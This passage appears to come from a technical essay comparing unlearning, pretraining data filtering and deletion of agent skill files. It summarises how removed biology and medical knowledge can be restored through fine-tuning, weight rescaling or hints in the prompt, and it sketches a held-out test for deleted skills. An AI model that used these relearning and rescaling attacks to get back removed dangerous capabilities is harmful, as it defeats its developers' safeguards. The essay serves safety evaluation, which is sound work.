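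Training data that is unrelated in both topic and form often restores less of the forgotten knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that unrelated data restored knowledge more slowly than the forget set did. But on a Harry Potter benchmark, Yoon and colleagues found that "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored knowledge about as well as passages about the characters. They attribute this to form, since the filler was about as similar in form to the test questions as the passages were. If one kind of unrelated text fails to restore the knowledge, that is therefore weak evidence that unlearning will survive ordinary fine-tuning.

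### Models that never saw the material

A developer can avoid the problem of suppressed knowledge by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology from the training data. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

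The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, whereas attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's representations of harmful text.

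Filtering did not stop the models from using the information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a nonexpert but easy for one who could read a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, until the researchers also retrained them. No combination of defenses withstood the abstract and retraining together.

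Later studies compare filtering with unlearning and with newer methods applied during the original training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of a model's weights for biology. Text labeled as biology could change only those weights, and the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. This method has an advantage over filtering when some biology text goes unlabeled, because the model still tends to store what it learns from that text in the reserved weights.

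In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data but used some of them for gradient ascent throughout training, taking one step to raise the loss on medicine for every 50 ordinary steps. Both studies measured how much retraining a model needed before it could predict text on the removed topic as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Millions of tokens needed | Biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) |
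|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering out documents | 85 to 92 | 0.10 |
| Newer method | 92 | 2.09 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, since the models, topics and training texts differ between columns. In the medicine column, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so its slightly better result doesn't show that RMU works better than filtering. RMU increased the retraining needed by only about half, while gradient ascent during training multiplied it by 20. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that RMU was easier to undo than filtering. A model unlearned with RMU needed about a third less retraining than one trained on data with whole documents filtered out, and a thirteenth as much as one trained on data with individual words and phrases removed.

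A model can learn material quickly even if it has never seen it before. In medicine, a filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to catch up. This may partly be because the test measured how well the model predicted medical text, which improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style, before it knows many facts.

### Why the speed of relearning can mislead

Rosati and colleagues argue that much of the resistance to relearning reported in *Deep Ignorance* comes from how the weights happen to encode the model. The same model can learn quickly or slowly depending on how its weights are scaled.

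Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $y = ab$. The pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give an output of 1. But a small training step changes the output by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second model therefore changes about 50 times as fast in training, even though the two behave identically beforehand.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled part of two *Deep Ignorance* models in a similar way, without changing the models' outputs. They then trained each version for 293 steps on questions about the removed topic.

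| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The slowed version of the unfiltered model did slightly worse on held-out questions than the ordinary filtered model, even though the slowed model had been trained on the dangerous material. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights.

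That conclusion is stronger than the results allow. The quick version of the filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered model on the held-out questions, although the gap could be chance, with only three runs of each. The training was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. But the experiment shows that relearning speed is a poor measure of what a model knows, since a model may relearn slowly and still have the knowledge, or learn quickly without ever having had it.

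This problem affects the held-out test less when the facts are arbitrary, because a model can't work out a random person's birthday from other people's birthdays, however fast it learns.

### Unlearning and skill deletion side by side

Unlearning can leave an ability behind because it may only suppress knowledge that is still in the weights. Deleting a skill file can also leave an ability behind, because the base model keeps whatever it already knew and none of it is suppressed.

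| | Unlearning | Filtering training data | Deleting a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights, after training | The data, before training | The files, but not the weights |
| What recovery needs | Usually retraining, sometimes only a prompt | The missing material, in training or in the prompt | A prompt, practice or a leftover copy |
| Cost of recovery in the studies | As little as 50 documents | From 100,000 to more than 300 million tokens | From one sentence to many attempts |
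| Harm to other abilities | Often some, occasionally collapse | Little or none | None in the weights |
| Right control | A model trained without the material and then retrained in the same way | Not needed, since the model itself never had the material | The same base model in a fresh system that never held the skill |

Access matters most in deciding how much to rely on either method. To retrain a model, an attacker needs a copy of its weights or a service that allows fine-tuning. Most people who use an agent through a company's website have neither. But anyone who can use the agent can type a hint about a deleted skill, and the agent may recover the procedure even without a hint. Retraining also changes the model permanently, whereas a hint normally has to be repeated in each new session unless the agent saves what it worked out.

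Unlearning also lowers a model's accuracy on neighboring subjects, which deleting a skill file does not do. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, RMU lowered accuracy by 28% on related subjects that the model was supposed to keep, such as college biology. An owner can, for example, delete the expense-claims skill without making the agent any worse at arithmetic.

The control is much easier to set up for skills. A researcher who studies unlearning may have to train an entire model without the forgotten material, while one who tests the deletion of a skill only has to start the same base model in a clean workspace, with no old sessions or memories. If the original agent does better after the deletion than this control, something must have survived in its files, notes or memory. If the two do equally well, the remaining ability comes from the base model.

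This works only if the model's weights don't already encode the skill's content. A base model's training data may include a popular public skill or the work of agents that used it. In either case, the model in the clean workspace would already have learned some of the content. The better control is then a model trained before the skill was published, though it may differ in other ways too.

Deleting a private skill can leave an agent with no knowledge of the skill's arbitrary details, which unlearning rarely achieves. If the company never used its approval codes in training, the weights contain no information about them and already meet Deeb and Roger's definition. Once the file and every copy are gone, the agent, like a filtered model, lacks the codes but can use them as soon as someone supplies them.

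O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without certain dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. A skill file could serve the same purpose as the database. Deleting the file would then remove much more of the capability than it does with today's general-purpose models, because the base model would lack the background knowledge to rebuild it.

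### Giving back half of a skill

To apply the held-out test to skills, a tester could put half of a deleted skill's items in the prompt and check whether the model supplies the other half better than it does when given none. No published study seems to have done this, but existing methods are enough to design the test.

First, the tester splits the skill's items at random into a group to show, $T$, and a group to hold back, $V$. The model then writes the full skill twice in separate sessions, once from a one-sentence topic and once from the topic plus the items in $T$. If $s_V(T)$ is the share of held-back items that the model supplies when it sees $T$, and $s_V(\varnothing)$ the share it supplies from the topic alone, then the benefit of having half the skill is

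$$R = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s_V(T) - s_V(\varnothing)\bigr],$$

averaged over many random splits and several attempts on each.

For example, suppose the expense-claims skill has 20 items and the tester holds back ten. The numbers below are invented.

| Type of held-back item | Number | Supplied from the topic alone | Supplied from half the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice, such as checking the total | 5 | 4 | 4 |
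| Steps that other steps imply | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Arbitrary approval codes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Here $R$ is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The breakdown is more useful than the average. The model could supply most of the general advice without help, so deleting the file didn't remove it. Someone with a partial copy could recover two of the three implied steps. The codes can't be recovered unless a copy exists.

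A positive $R$ would mean something slightly different from a recovery in a relearning attack. Deeb and Roger want to know whether information was still in the weights, so they need facts that are independent of one another. They warn that their test is therefore unsuitable for an ability such as coding, where knowing one part helps with the others. The steps of a skill usually depend on each other in the same way. That dependence is worth measuring when deciding whether a deletion is safe, because it determines how much of the skill an agent could reconstruct from a surviving fragment.

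Showing the model half of a skill could also help simply because the items reveal how detailed the expert's writing is. The model may then write longer and more specific items, some of which happen to match. Yoon and colleagues' finding about sentence structure shows that form alone can have a large effect. The tester should therefore add a third condition in which the model sees the topic and half of an unrelated skill written in the same style. If that helps just as much, the benefit comes from the style.

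Asking for exact codes provides a separate check, because a model can hardly guess one and the rest of the skill shouldn't imply it. If the model still supplies the right code, it must have learned it in training or read it in a copy that the deletion missed.

*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a similar split for testing whether a model has relearned a procedure. The model is trained on the correct answers to 57 additions and tested on 24 others. It has relearned how to add if it also improves on the 24, but has memorized answers if it improves only on the 57. A tester could make the same distinction for a skill by running the agent on new tasks that require the held-back steps, instead of only comparing texts.

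That would mean measuring four scores: with no skill, with the half the model saw, with that half plus the model's additions, and with the full skill. If the scores were 0.15, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.90, the additions would have recovered 0.05 of the missing 0.45. The additions could also lower the score, as self-written skills did on SkillsBench, because a wrong code or step can do more harm than a missing one.

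The closest evidence suggests that the benefit would be small for the details that matter most. In Guo and colleagues' rewriting experiment, models rarely restored lost items outside their prior, even when given the rest of the skill, although they were not asked to fill gaps.
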